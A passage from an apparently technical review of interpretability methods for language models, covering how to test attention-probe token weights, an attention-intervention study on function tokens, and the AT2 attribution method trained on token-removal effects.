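- Tokens near the end of a prompt may affect the reply more for reasons unrelated to the probe, and models often give the first token unusually large attention. The two groups should therefore have similar positions.
- The replacements should change the activations by similar amounts.
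- The high-weight tokens may also have larger scores, so the researcher should rank tokens by score and by contribution too.
- Several positions may hold copies of the same information. Replacing one of them might then have no effect, so the test should also replace groups of tokens together.

A query vector trained on random labels would give a useful baseline. If its top tokens affect the reply as much as the real probe's do, the real probe's weights find nothing more than any search for distinctive words would.

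Replacing whole activations is also safer than replacing only the part along the value vector. Jiang cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which changing part of an activation altered the output through an otherwise dormant pathway.

### Changing the model's own attention

The model's own attention weights are a more direct candidate for an explanation, because the model computes with them. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) tested whether attention to function tokens, such as articles, prepositions and punctuation, helps small language models keep track of context. They added a constant to these tokens' attention logits in every layer and head.

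At the largest constant, 2, average attention to function tokens rose by 16% to 24%, but performance did not consistently improve. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no significant improvement on the study's measure of degradation with distance. OPT-1.3B improved by an average of 1.6 percentage points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens and got slightly worse beyond 40. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse by up to 5 points, but this result is based on only two runs.

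Inserting new commas between content words worked better. In GPT-2, at a distance of 80 tokens, an added comma lowered the target word's probability by 0.007, while a random content word lowered it by 0.029. Dangal and Shakya conclude that function tokens help through what their hidden states compute, not through the attention they receive. The comparison is imperfect because they inserted the content words at random places rather than where they put the commas.

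The null results have limits too. A constant of 2 multiplies a token's attention weight by up to 7.4 before normalisation, so a rise of 16% to 24% is modest. Dangal and Shakya also verified this rise only for tokens five places away, while the effects they were looking for involve distances of up to 90.

Dangal and Shakya's other argument against attention is less convincing. Average attention at 80 tokens was 90% lower than at five tokens in LLaMA-3.2-1B, and 82% lower in OPT-1.3B. LLaMA recalled a name at that distance in 58.5% of trials, and OPT in 84.0%. They call this the opposite of what one would expect from fading attention, even though the model whose attention faded more also recalled less.

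If more attention to a token doesn't reliably give it more influence, interpreting a probe's weights requires even more caution, because the model never computes those weights.

### Training on the effect of removal

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, offer a way to make attention weights more useful. They use the weights as inputs to a predictor and train it on what happens when tokens are removed. The method, called AT2, gives token i the score

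τᵢ = Σₗₕ θₗₕAₗₕ(i)

Here Aₗₕ(i) is the attention that head h in layer l gives to token i, averaged over the words of the response. The learned coefficient θₗₕ sets how much that head counts.

To train the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues first let the model write a response. They then hide a random half of the source tokens by blocking all attention to them, and measure how probable the same response is then. Training adjusts the coefficients until the summed scores of the remaining tokens correlate with the log-odds of the response. With 2,000 examples and 32 random removals for each, training takes about as much compute as 64,000 runs of the model, but scoring a new text requires no removals.

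In one example, the question is how long a kicker's shortest field goal was, according to a report on an American football game. The head with the highest coefficient attended to parts of the report relevant to the answer, while the head with the coefficient closest to zero attended to seemingly unrelated parts. Plain averaging gives both heads the same weight, and here it scored a seemingly arbitrary token highest.

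Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on three models. They measured how much the log-probability of a response fell after they removed the five highest-scoring sources, and how well the scores predicted the effects of random removals. AT2 beat averaged attention and a gradient method, and roughly matched a method that needs at least 32 runs of the model for every new text. Computing AT2's scores took less than half the time of a single run. Coefficients trained on general instructions worked about as well as those trained on the task itself.

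The main difference from an attention probe is the training target.

| | Attention probe | AT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training target | The text's class label | The probability of the model's response after removing tokens |
| Learned numbers | A query vector and a value vector | One coefficient per attention head |
| Meaning of a high value | The token counts for more in the probe's output | Removing the token should make the response less likely |
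| Effect of replacing the layers after the probed one | None | The targets change |

A high AT2 score predicts that removing the token will change the model's response, which a researcher can test, but the prediction is inexact. For example, if either of two tokens is enough to produce the response, a linear fit to random removals gives each half the credit, yet removing only one has no effect. The scores also predict which tokens matter without explaining how the model uses them. Because they concern the model's response, they cannot explain why a separate probe raised an alarm.

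A probe can also be trained on causal labels. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues, 2026) labels steps in mathematical reasoning by whether the model could still reach the right answer without them. The probe averages the activations over a step's tokens and passes the result to a small MLP. It identified the important steps with at least 80% accuracy, while a strong language model that read only the text reached at most 60%. The labels record which steps the model needs, but the probe only reads activations, so its accuracy doesn't show that the model uses this information about importance as it reasons.

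The two approaches could be combined in an attention probe. The value vector would still learn from class labels, while the query vector would learn to give each token a weight that matches the measured effect of hiding it from the model. The weights would then be testable predictions of how much each token affects the model's reply. The probe might become less accurate, because the tokens that most affect a reply are not necessarily the ones where the class is easiest to read.
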